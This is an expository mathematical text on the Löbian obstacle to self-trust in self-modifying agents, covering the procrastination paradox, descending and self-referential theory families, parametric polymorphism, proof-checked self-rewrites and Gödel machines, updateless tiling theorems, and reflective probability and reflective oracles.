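Suppose a parent uses a theory T and has a goal G. It takes an action only if T proves that taking it leads to G. The parent is considering whether to build an offspring with the same rule, theory and goal. For each action the offspring might take, let b be the sentence that it takes that action. The parent would like to reason as follows:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
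|---|---|---|
| 1 | b → □(b → G) | the offspring acts only on a proof |
| 2 | □(b → G) → (b → G) | whatever T proves is true |
| 3 | b → G | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | if the parent builds the offspring, it takes some action | assumption about the offspring |
| 5 | if the parent builds the offspring, then G | line 3 for every action, and line 4 |

Löb's theorem rules out line 2, because T proves □(b → G) → (b → G) only if it already proves b → G. So the parent can complete the argument only if it has already shown, without relying on the offspring, that every action open to the offspring leads to G, including the disastrous actions that the offspring would never choose.

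The diagonal lemma lets us enlarge T by adding □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, where □ means provability in the enlarged theory. The enlarged theory is inconsistent, as GL is when we add □A → A to it.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the inability to form this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle. The parent can still check each line of a proof of b → G that the offspring has already found, and accept the conclusion. But it has to decide whether to approve the offspring before those proofs exist, and it wants an offspring that can handle situations the parent hasn't worked through. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required any solution to allow for this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates their condition, the Vingean Principle, as requiring that a result about trust allow for a parent that can't predict what its offspring will do.

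### The procrastination paradox

Accepting line 2 can lead to a terrible decision, even though the line may seem obviously true and Löb's theorem may seem like a technical nuisance. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give an example in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It waits only if it can prove that the button will be pressed anyway, and otherwise it presses the button.

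Suppose the agent trusts everything its later self proves. It reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

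If the agent searches through all proofs, we can write this as an equation. Let p be "the button is eventually pressed". All the steps are alike, so the agent presses exactly when T doesn't prove p:

p ↔ ¬□p.

If T also proves □p → p, then T proves p, because p follows whether or not □p holds. The agent finds this proof and waits, which makes p false.

Without the extra trust, p is Gödel's sentence. If T is sound, it doesn't prove p, so the agent presses the button at the first step. The Löbian obstacle protects the agent by preventing it from justifying the delay. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also point out that the informal reasoning requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, not formal logic.

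### A weaker theory for each generation

Löb's theorem applies only when the parent and offspring use the same theory, so the parent could give the offspring a weaker one. Write □[S]φ for "the theory S proves φ". Let R₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let Rₙ₊₁ be Rₙ together with

□[Rₙ]φ → φ

for every formula φ. A parent that uses R₇ can then prove line 2 for an offspring that uses R₆. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with a certain large infinite set, a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

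But this parent and its descendants can rewrite themselves only seven times. The last descendant uses R₀ and can't justify an offspring by this argument. Starting at R₁₀₀₀ leads to the same limit after a thousand rewrites.

We can make the first theory stronger than every Rₙ by indexing theories with ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and beyond. Let R_ω be the union of all the Rₙ. It proves the soundness of each Rₙ because it contains Rₙ₊₁. R_{ω+1} adds the soundness of R_ω, and we can continue in the same way.

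A parent that uses R_ω doesn't have a fixed number of generations ahead of it. But it must choose a particular Rₙ for its offspring, and if it chooses R₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, only a million further generations can follow. A parent at ω + ω has to choose something like ω + 5, and five generations later its descendant is at ω and has to choose a finite number.

The line of descendants ends however large the starting ordinal is. Every nonempty set of ordinals has a smallest member, so a sequence of ordinals that decreases at each step ends after finitely many steps. A larger starting ordinal only lets the parent delay the choice of a number.

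### A family of theories that never runs out

To avoid running out of theories, we could number them the other way. We want an infinite family T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory trusts the next. The parent uses Tₙ and its offspring uses Tₙ₊₁.

Write Con(S) for ¬□[S]⊥, the statement that S is consistent. The simplest definition would be

Tₙ := PA + Con(Tₙ₊₁).

This definition is circular, because each axiom refers to the next theory, whose axiom refers to the one after that. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a circular definition like this one. But the theories it picks out can still be useless. Let I be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent". PA proves each of these lines:

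| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □I → every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent | every Tₙ contains PA |
| 2 | every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent | the definition |
| 3 | □I → I | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | I | Löb's theorem |

Since PA proves I, every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. Its own axiom states the opposite, so every Tₙ is inconsistent.

The way out is to stop PA from proving line 2. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a construction that he worked out with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It puts a condition in front of each axiom:

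Tₙ := PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)),

where ψ(n) means "n is not the Gödel number of a ZFC proof of ⊥".

We can get this family from the parametric diagonal lemma. Let G(m, n) be the following formula:

If ψ(n), then PA is consistent with the sentence we get by substituting n + 1 into the formula with code m.

The lemma gives a formula α(n) such that

PA ⊢ ∀n (α(n) ↔ G(⌜α⌝, n)).

Let Tₙ be PA + α(n). The axiom α(n) is equivalent to ψ(n) → Con(PA + α(n + 1)), as required. The single formula α generates all the axioms, so we don't have to write down infinitely many in advance.

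If ZFC is consistent, then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n. So T₁₀₀₀ proves ψ(1000), and therefore Con(T₁₀₀₁), and the same holds for every other number. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. PA therefore can't prove line 2 of the table, and the Löbian argument fails.

### Why the family is sound

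The proof that these theories are consistent uses ZFC's consistency as an assumption from outside:

1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that encodes a ZFC proof of ⊥.
2. PA can check this proof, so it refutes ψ(n). The axiom of Tₙ then holds trivially, and Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
3. For every smaller number, PA proves ψ. So Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and so on up to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+n.
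4. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
5. Now step outside ZFC and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this by checking the contradiction. By step 4 it then proves its own consistency, so ZFC is inconsistent.

If ZFC is consistent, then so is T₀, and the consistency of the other theories follows by induction. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. Since Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), Tₙ would then be inconsistent too.

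The only axiom of Tₙ beyond those of PA is ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁). This axiom is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ is sound.

Fallenstein also gives a version with a weaker outside assumption. It replaces ZFC with T₀ itself, so the condition becomes "n does not encode a proof of ⊥ in T₀". If T₀ were inconsistent, by the same reasoning it would be equivalent to one of the theories PA+n. So it is enough to assume that every PA+n is consistent.

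### Which goals the family can handle

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is all the parent needs for some goals, such as those stated as Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence has the form "for every x, C(x)", where C is a property that a bounded computation can check. "The world is never destroyed" has this form if a bounded computation can determine whether the world is destroyed before a given time.

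Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves a Π₁ sentence φ. If φ were false, there would be a counterexample, and PA could check it and refute φ. Then Tₙ₊₁ would both prove and refute φ, contradicting Con(Tₙ₊₁). So φ is true. Tₙ can carry out this argument, and therefore proves

□[Tₙ₊₁]φ → φ

for every Π₁ sentence φ. If G is a Π₁ goal and b is checkable, then b → G is also Π₁. This gives line 2 of the parent's argument, with Tₙ for the parent and Tₙ₊₁ for the offspring. The line of descendants never has to end.

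Each theory is weaker than the one before it. Tₙ proves the Π₁ axiom of Tₙ₊₁, and so proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does. It also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ can't. But Fallenstein points out that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, which logicians use to measure strength, are all the same from some point on, because they never increase and can't decrease infinitely often. Fallenstein conjectures that all of them equal PA's ordinal.

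The obvious objection is that the family is artificial, since whether some number encodes a ZFC proof of ⊥ has nothing to do with the agent's goals. The designer believes ψ(n) is true for every n and relies on this, but the construction works only because PA can't prove it. Dropping ψ(n) from the axiom makes the theories inconsistent. The construction shows that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out endless trust, but it gives no independent reason for an agent to adopt these axioms.

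### How much trust an endless family can have

We might hope for a similar family of theories that works for all goals. Fallenstein says that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's family went further than his, since each theory proved the next one sound for every formula. Those theories are consistent but unsound.

A version of the procrastination paradox explains why. Suppose the agent at step n uses Tₙ, and let pₙ be the sentence that the button is pressed at step n or later. The agent at step n waits exactly when Tₙ proves pₙ₊₁. Tₙ proves that at step n + 1, the agent either presses the button or waits because Tₙ₊₁ proves pₙ₊₂. If Tₙ also proves that pₙ₊₂ is true if Tₙ₊₁ proves it, then Tₙ proves that the button is pressed in either case, so it proves pₙ₊₁.

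This holds for every n, so all the agents wait and nobody ever presses the button. Every Tₙ has proved a falsehood.

The argument needs trust only in the sentences pₙ, each of which states that there is a step at which no number encodes a certain proof. These are Σ₂ sentences, meaning that they have the form "there is an x such that for every y, C(x, y)". So no computable sequence of theories that are right about Σ₂ sentences can have each theory prove that the next is right about them too. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved this theorem. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) includes it and summarises the general pattern that descending sequences are either hard to describe or contain unsound theories.

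Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, prove a stronger result for theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers. They want to explain why the theories mathematicians use in practice seem to be well-ordered by strength, even though people can construct artificial descending chains. To do this, they look at Π¹₁ sentences, which have the form "for every set X of numbers, A(X)", where A quantifies only over numbers. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all the Π¹₁ sentences it proves are true. They consider only theories that extend ACA₀, a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers.

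Pakhomov and Walsh prove in "Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis" that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories, computable or not, in which each theory proves the next one Π¹₁-sound. They can therefore assign each such theory an ordinal, called its reflection rank. If each parent agent proves that its offspring's theory is Π¹₁-sound, the rank falls with each generation, and the line ends after finitely many steps.

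| What each theory proves about the next | Is an endless family possible? |
|---|---|
| it is consistent, and so right about Π₁ sentences | yes, Fallenstein's family is sound |
| it is right about Σ₂ sentences | not if the sequence is computable and the theories are right about them too |
| it is right about all arithmetic sentences | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's family is consistent but unsound |
| it is Π¹₁-sound, and extends ACA₀ | not if the theories are Π¹₁-sound |

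Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, study the Σ₂ case, which they state as 2-consistency, for sequences that are harder to describe. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov had each asked whether the theorem extends to sequences computable with a halting oracle. The answer depends on how complex the sequence's definition is and on how we present the sequence. This matters less for agents, since a parent has to write its offspring's code and so needs a sequence it can compute without an oracle.

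### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also proposed a repair, called parametric polymorphism, in which the parent and offspring use the same theory. In programming, programmers write a polymorphic function once for many types of data. Similarly, the agents write each proof once for many values of a number.

We add a new constant κ to the language of PA. It stands for some natural number, but no axiom states which one. The theory Tκ has the axioms of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

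κ > 0 → (□[Tκ]φ → φ⁻),

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. In other words, if Tκ proves something about κ, then it is true of the number before κ. The axiom mentions provability in the theory that it helps define, so we again need diagonalization to write it.

If φ is ⊥, the axiom gives κ > 0 → Con(Tκ). This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Tκ doesn't prove κ > 0.

Everything Tκ proves is true for every value of κ, which we can show by induction:

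- If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because their condition κ > 0 is false. The other axioms are those of PA, so all the theorems are true.
- Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with n in place of κ, which is what φ⁻ states. So the new axioms are true, and therefore so are all the theorems.

To use the theory, we have to put κ into the goal. Let safe(t, κ) mean that nothing goes wrong in the κ steps from time t onward. The agent at time t takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action leads to safe(t, κ). Suppose a parent at time t can build an offspring, which takes over at time t + 1, and suppose the building step itself is harmless. The parent reasons as follows about what happens if it builds the offspring:

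| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b → □[Tκ](b → safe(t + 1, κ)) | the offspring acts only on a proof |
| 2 | κ > 0 → (b → safe(t + 1, κ − 1)) | line 1 and the new axiom |
| 3 | κ > 0 → safe(t, κ) | line 2 and one harmless step |
| 4 | κ = 0 → safe(t, κ) | there are no steps to check |
| 5 | safe(t, κ) | lines 3 and 4 |

The parent loses one step when it trusts the offspring, but makes up for it by covering the first step itself. The offspring can build its own offspring for the same reason, so the design tiles. Since the theorem is true for every value of κ, we can conclude from outside the system that nothing ever goes wrong.

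The agent can't draw this conclusion. Since it can't prove κ > 0, it can't infer from its proof of safe(t, κ) even that the next step is safe.

The parent also can no longer learn plain mathematical facts from its offspring. If the offspring proves a theorem that doesn't mention κ, the parent can conclude only "if κ > 0, then the theorem is true". If the theorem comes from the offspring's own offspring, the condition becomes κ > 1, and the threshold rises with each further generation.

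Finally, the method doesn't suit goals the agent can put off. In the button problem, we could change the goal to "the button is pressed within κ steps". The parent would then have to prove this even when κ is 0, but the button can't be pressed within 0 steps. So the parent can't justify waiting. This is the right result for the button, but an agent would have the same difficulty with any task it should leave to its offspring.

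### Checking rewrites that someone else suggests

Fallenstein and Soares apply these ideas to an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent has an untrusted suggester and a verifier. The suggester uses the agent's observation to propose an action, with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as a fallback action, which might be to do nothing. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the fallback.

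The suggester can be very intelligent and can even have different goals from its designers. If the theory is sound, the agent never does worse than its fallback, as the agent defines expected utility.

Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite with a new suggester, a new fallback and a verifier that uses a theory T′. The proof must show that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and that the rewritten agent does at least as well as its new fallback. The second part requires showing that whatever T′ proves about expected utility is true, which is the same step as line 2 of the parent's argument. If T′ is the agent's own theory, the agent can't take this step, even for a rewrite that leaves the verifier unchanged.

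Fallenstein and Soares consider two partial solutions, the finite sequence of weaker theories and Fallenstein's infinite family. They call the first not particularly satisfactory. The second works only for Π₁ sentences, and "this action's total reward is at least the fallback's" doesn't look like one, because the totals may be infinite sums.

They solve this by discounting later rewards. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the reward at step t by a discount factor γₜ, where all the factors together have a finite sum. After adding up the first N rewards of an action, we know that the remaining ones contribute at least 0 and at most the sum of the remaining discount factors. With γₜ = 1/2ᵗ, for example, everything after step 10 adds at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The claim that the action is at least as good as the fallback is then equivalent to this:

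For all N and M, the sum of the action's first N discounted rewards, plus the largest possible remainder, is at least the sum of the fallback's first M discounted rewards.

If the rewards, the discount factors, and the sum of the discount factors are all computable rational numbers, each of these comparisons is a finite calculation. The whole claim is therefore a Π₁ sentence, and an agent that uses Tₙ can trust a successor that proves it in Tₙ₊₁.

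### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares describe it in their own terms as a suggester and verifier whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine, and they find two difficulties with the design.

A Gödel machine can't prove that its successor's theory is consistent if the successor uses the same theory it does. Each successor could use a weaker theory than the last, but this is considered undesirable.

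The second difficulty comes from the fallback, which is for the machine to stay as it is. To justify a rewrite, the machine has to prove that rewriting is better than staying unchanged. But if its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could accept any proposal, and might by luck accept the best possible one. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better. A fallback such as "do nothing" avoids the difficulty because its value doesn't depend on future proofs.

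These results apply to a version of the Gödel machine that Fallenstein and Soares translated into their framework. They still allow the machine to rewrite itself when it can prove that a change is good without appealing to the soundness of its own theory. For example, it could prove this about a rewrite that speeds up one routine without changing its output, provided it can compare the rewrite with the alternative directly.

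Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that uses no proofs. It keeps a growing archive of agents, creates new ones by having agents modify their own code, and scores the new agents on practical tasks. Löb's theorem doesn't limit this process, since no agent has to prove that its successor is trustworthy. But the scores cover only the tested tasks, whereas line 5 of the parent's argument covers everything the offspring might do. A modified agent could also do well on the tasks while being worse at producing good successors.

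### Expected utility instead of proof

Demski and colleagues still aim to prove theorems about tiling, but they study agents that maximise expected utility without having to prove that their actions are safe. They cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that one agent trusts another if the first doesn't prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The two agents can be the same agent at different times, a human and an AI system, or an AI system and the human who wants to shut it down.

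Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which comes in two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every possible observation. UDT 1.0 considers each observation separately and picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its initial beliefs.

Self-modifying actions force the agent to take certain actions in other situations. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as pretending to use a soldering iron on one's own circuits.

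For UDT 1.1, the result needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which states that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to, not on whether the agent gets there by modifying itself. For every self-modifying policy, another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification and is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation. It never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict, so the theorem doesn't address the Vingean Principle.

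UDT 1.0 makes its decisions separately, and they may fit together badly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must choose twice between a red and a green button, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. Choosing green both times pays $10, choosing red both times pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, then green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q. So it presses red whenever q is above 2/3, and it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. It would force its other choice to be green if it could.

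A theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such cases. The paper's second theorem assumes that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers the action separately. Demski and colleagues object that this mostly assumes the result, because the agent trusts itself without reasoning about how it makes decisions.

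The third theorem uses five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action forces exactly one other choice, and that choice isn't itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing a choice is worth exactly as much as making the same choice without being forced.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the agent learns only that its second choice will be part of the best pair of choices, it expects at least the value of the best pair.
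- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that its best second choice on its own is also the second half of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it uses UDT 1.0.

Suppose a self-modifying action m would force the choice x in some other situation. The proof compares the following values, each at least as high as the one before:

| Line | Expected utility of | Reason |
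|---|---|---|
| 1 | taking m | |
| 2 | taking m's harmless counterpart and later choosing x | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 3 | the best pair of choices, with no self-modification in the first | definition of "best" |
| 4 | the best such first choice, if the second is whatever belongs to the best pair | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 5 | the best such first choice, if the second is whatever UDT 1.0 picks | Action Coordination |
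| 6 | the best such first choice | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So m is never strictly better than the best action without self-modification. The agent only needs to know how it will make its second choice, not which choice it will make. In this respect, the theorem achieves what the parent in the first argument couldn't.

The theorem assumes Faith in Joint Argmax, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. The assumption also allows the agent to overestimate the value of its later choice. An overconfident agent would satisfy the theorem and keep its design even if a modification would help, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent is right to keep its design.

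The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification. An agent may still be indifferent between modifying itself and not, and the theorem doesn't determine what it does then. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They expect a realistic version to need a theory of agents that haven't finished their calculations, and they suggest starting from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences.

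### Letting the agent make mistakes

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, tries to remove the strongest assumption. It first lets the agent underestimate the value of the best pair by up to ε. This error enters the table only at line 4, and no later step increases it, so a self-modifying action can look better than the best alternative by at most ε.

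The manuscript then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same decision and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions on its learning, its average error over all rounds tends to zero. But a low average still allows occasional large errors, and a single one can do lasting harm if it leads the agent to make a permanent change to itself.

One of the remaining conditions is that the probability of each choice in one situation doesn't depend on the choice in the other. The manuscript gives an example of what can go wrong without it. These are the values of two first choices, depending on the second choice:

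| | Second choice X | Second choice Y |
|---|---|---|
| First choice A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First choice B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But suppose the agent believes that if it chooses A, its second choice will be Y, and if it chooses B, its second choice will be X. Then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8, so the agent chooses B.

The manuscript gives two ways to do without this condition. The agent can accept the best result within a restricted set of situations, which may not include the best result overall. Or it can commit to trying every pair of choices infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It can do this without modifying itself, because by Fine-Grained Fairness the harmless counterpart of a self-modification has the same value. This second method isn't available to an agent that decides only once. Both methods assume that the successor keeps using the same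 system of beliefs, and the manuscript leaves open what happens when the successor has its own.

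## Replacing proof with probability so that self-prediction has a solution

The fixed-point theorems for modalized equations apply only if every self-reference is inside a provability box. They cover an agent that asks whether PA proves what it will do, but not one that has to predict its own output or estimate how likely one of its own beliefs is to be true. The expected-utility agents at the end of the last section assigned probabilities to their own later choices, so we need to know whether such probabilities can be consistent.

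### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor announces 0 or 1 as a program's output, and the program reads the announcement and returns the other number. The announcement b would be correct only if b = 1 − b, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Keeping the announcement secret doesn't help if the predictor is itself a program, because by the recursion theorem there is a program that runs the predictor on its own code and returns the opposite of the prediction.

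Now suppose the predictor announces a probability x that the program returns 1, and the program then returns 1 with probability 1 − x. The announcement x = 1/2 is correct. More generally, let f(x) be the probability that the program returns 1 after the announcement x. If f is continuous, some announcement is correct, because f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it equals 0 for some x in [0, 1].

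But a program's reaction can also jump. If it returns 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, no announcement is correct. We can restore a solution by allowing any probability from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. The graph of f then includes a vertical line segment there, and x = 1/2 is correct.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers such cases. Let F be a rule that assigns to each point x of a set K a whole set F(x) of acceptable points of K. Some x belongs to its own F(x) if these conditions hold:

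- K is nonempty, compact and convex, like the interval from 0 to 1.
- Every F(x) is nonempty and convex, so it has no gaps.
- F has a closed graph. This means that if xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x).

In our example, F(x) contains only 1 when x is below 1/2, only 0 when x is above 1/2, and the whole interval when x is 1/2. Ky Fan extended the theorem in 1952 to infinite-dimensional spaces, which we need to assign probabilities to all sentences or all programs at once.

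### A language that contains its own probabilities

Tarski's theorem implies that PA can't define truth for its own sentences. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, offers a way around this by showing that a language can contain its own probability function. MIRI announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

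We start with a theory T, such as PA, and add a symbol P to its language. We also want a function, also called P, that assigns a probability to every sentence of the extended language. P(φ) is the number that the function assigns to φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) is an expression in the language.

The function P has to be coherent, meaning that it comes from a probability distribution over the consistent theories that extend T and settle every sentence. So theorems of T get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

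Coherence doesn't yet connect the symbol to the function. A coherent function could assign probability 1 to φ and also to the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) = 0". The reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

For example, if φ has probability 0.7, then "P(⌜φ⌝) is between 0.69 and 0.71" has probability 1, as does the same sentence with any narrower interval around 0.7.

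The theorem would be trivial if φ could not contain the new symbol, because a function with only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the LessWrong post that presented the result, noticed that the draft stated the theorem only for sentences of the original language. The reply was that the statement had a typo and the proof covered the extended language.

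### "My probability is below one half"

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. We can test possible values of P(G):

| P(G) | What the reflection principle gives | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2" has probability 1 | P(G) = 1, a contradiction |
| 0.6 | "P(⌜G⌝) > 1/2" has probability 1 | P(G) = 0, a contradiction |
| 0.5 | "P(⌜G⌝) is between 0.499 and 0.501" has probability 1, and likewise for narrower intervals | no contradiction |

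Every value below 1/2 fails for the same reason as 0.4, and every value above 1/2 fails for the same reason as 0.6, so P(G) = 1/2. Since G is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2", that sentence also has probability 1/2. P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) lies in any given open interval around 1/2, however narrow, but only probability 1/2 to the statement that it is slightly below 1/2.

The strict inequalities make this possible. If the principle used ≤ instead, 1/2 ≤ P(G) ≤ 1 would give probability 1 to "1/2 ≤ P(⌜G⌝)", which is equivalent to ¬G. P(G) would then be 0, contradicting 1/2 ≤ P(G), so no possible value would be left for P(G).

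### How Kakutani's theorem gives the function

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof that some coherent function satisfies the reflection principle. Let K be the set of coherent functions. For each P in K, let F(P) be the set of all Q in K that assign probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever a < P(φ) < b. If P belongs to F(P), then P assigns probability 1 to these statements about its own values, which is what the reflection principle requires.

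K is compact and convex, so we have to check the conditions on F:

- F(P) is nonempty. Take any model of T and interpret the new symbol as the function P. Let Q assign 1 to the sentences that are true in this model and 0 to the rest.
- F(P) is convex. If two functions both assign probability 1 to a sentence, so does any average of them.
- F has a closed graph. Suppose Pₙ approaches P, Qₙ approaches Q, and each Qₙ is in F(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n, so Qₙ assigns probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b", and therefore so does Q.

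The last step would fail with ≤, because if P(φ) is exactly 1/2, the values Pₙ(φ) could approach it from below without any of them reaching 1/2.

### What this method gives up

The function can't represent its own values exactly, and it assigns probability 1 to some false statements about them. Let J be a sentence with J ↔ P(⌜J⌝) < 1. If P(J) were below 1, then "P(⌜J⌝) < 1" would have probability 1 by reflection, and so would J. So P(J) = 1. Since J is equivalent to "P(⌜J⌝) < 1", the function also assigns probability 1 to that statement, which is false.

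The paper describes Tarski's theorem as "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision" that certainty requires. J shows that the remaining error, though infinitely small as a number, can still produce a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

J also shows why a reflective function can't assign probability 1 to the claim that it is reflective. Suppose it assigned probability 1 to its own coherence and to the reflection principle, written as a general statement about the symbol P. It already assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜J⌝) < 1". By the principle, it would also assign probability 1 to the claim that this sentence has probability 1, and therefore to "P(⌜J⌝) = 1", which contradicts "P(⌜J⌝) < 1".

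An agent could still make the mistake from the five-and-ten problem. One commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers a sentence with the threshold 0.1, which therefore has probability 0.1. Action A pays $10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, so it should be worth about $9, while action B pays $5. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take B. It then assigns A an infinitely small probability, and the reflection principle doesn't constrain the ratio of two infinitely small probabilities. The agent can therefore estimate that the sentence is more than 50% likely given A. A then seems worth less than $5, so the agent takes B.

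### Computing a reflective distribution

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective function exists, but not how to compute it. No program can approximate a coherent function over PA to arbitrary precision. If one could, we could run it on each sentence until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. This would separate PA's theorems from the sentences PA refutes, which no algorithm can do.

The next best option is a limit-computable function. A program can keep revising its estimates of the function's values so that they converge to the right ones, but we never know how close they are. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, constructs such a function. It also replaces the new symbol with a formula of arithmetic, so the function is reflective about its own definition.

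The construction's first step is much like the chicken rule. It searches for a proof in T that the function doesn't have a certain finite pattern of values, and if it finds one, it gives the function that pattern. So a consistent T can't rule out any finite pattern, which leaves room for the function to assign accurate probabilities to statements about itself. But this also means T can prove hardly anything about the function, so an agent couldn't use T to reason about its own probabilities in much detail.

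### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, apply the same idea to programs. They consider machines that can flip coins and consult an oracle. A question consists of a machine M and a rational number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. If M always halts with 0 or 1, the oracle must answer as follows:

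| Probability that M returns 1 | Answer |
|---|---|
| greater than p | yes |
| less than p | no |
| exactly p | yes or no, at random with any probability |

Repeated questions get independent answers. The last row does the work of the strict inequalities in the reflection principle.

Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x is above 1/2, the oracle must answer yes, so x = 1 and 1 − x = 0. If 1 − x is below 1/2, the oracle must answer no, so x = 0 and 1 − x = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x = 1/2. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same argument shows that the machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7.

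A machine can find its own probability to any precision by repeated halving. It first checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. It can never confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2, because the answer is random in that case.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins $1 if the choices match, and the second wins $1 if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other here, because the player who was going to lose would switch. An ordinary halting oracle doesn't help, since it only answers questions about programs that don't use the oracle.

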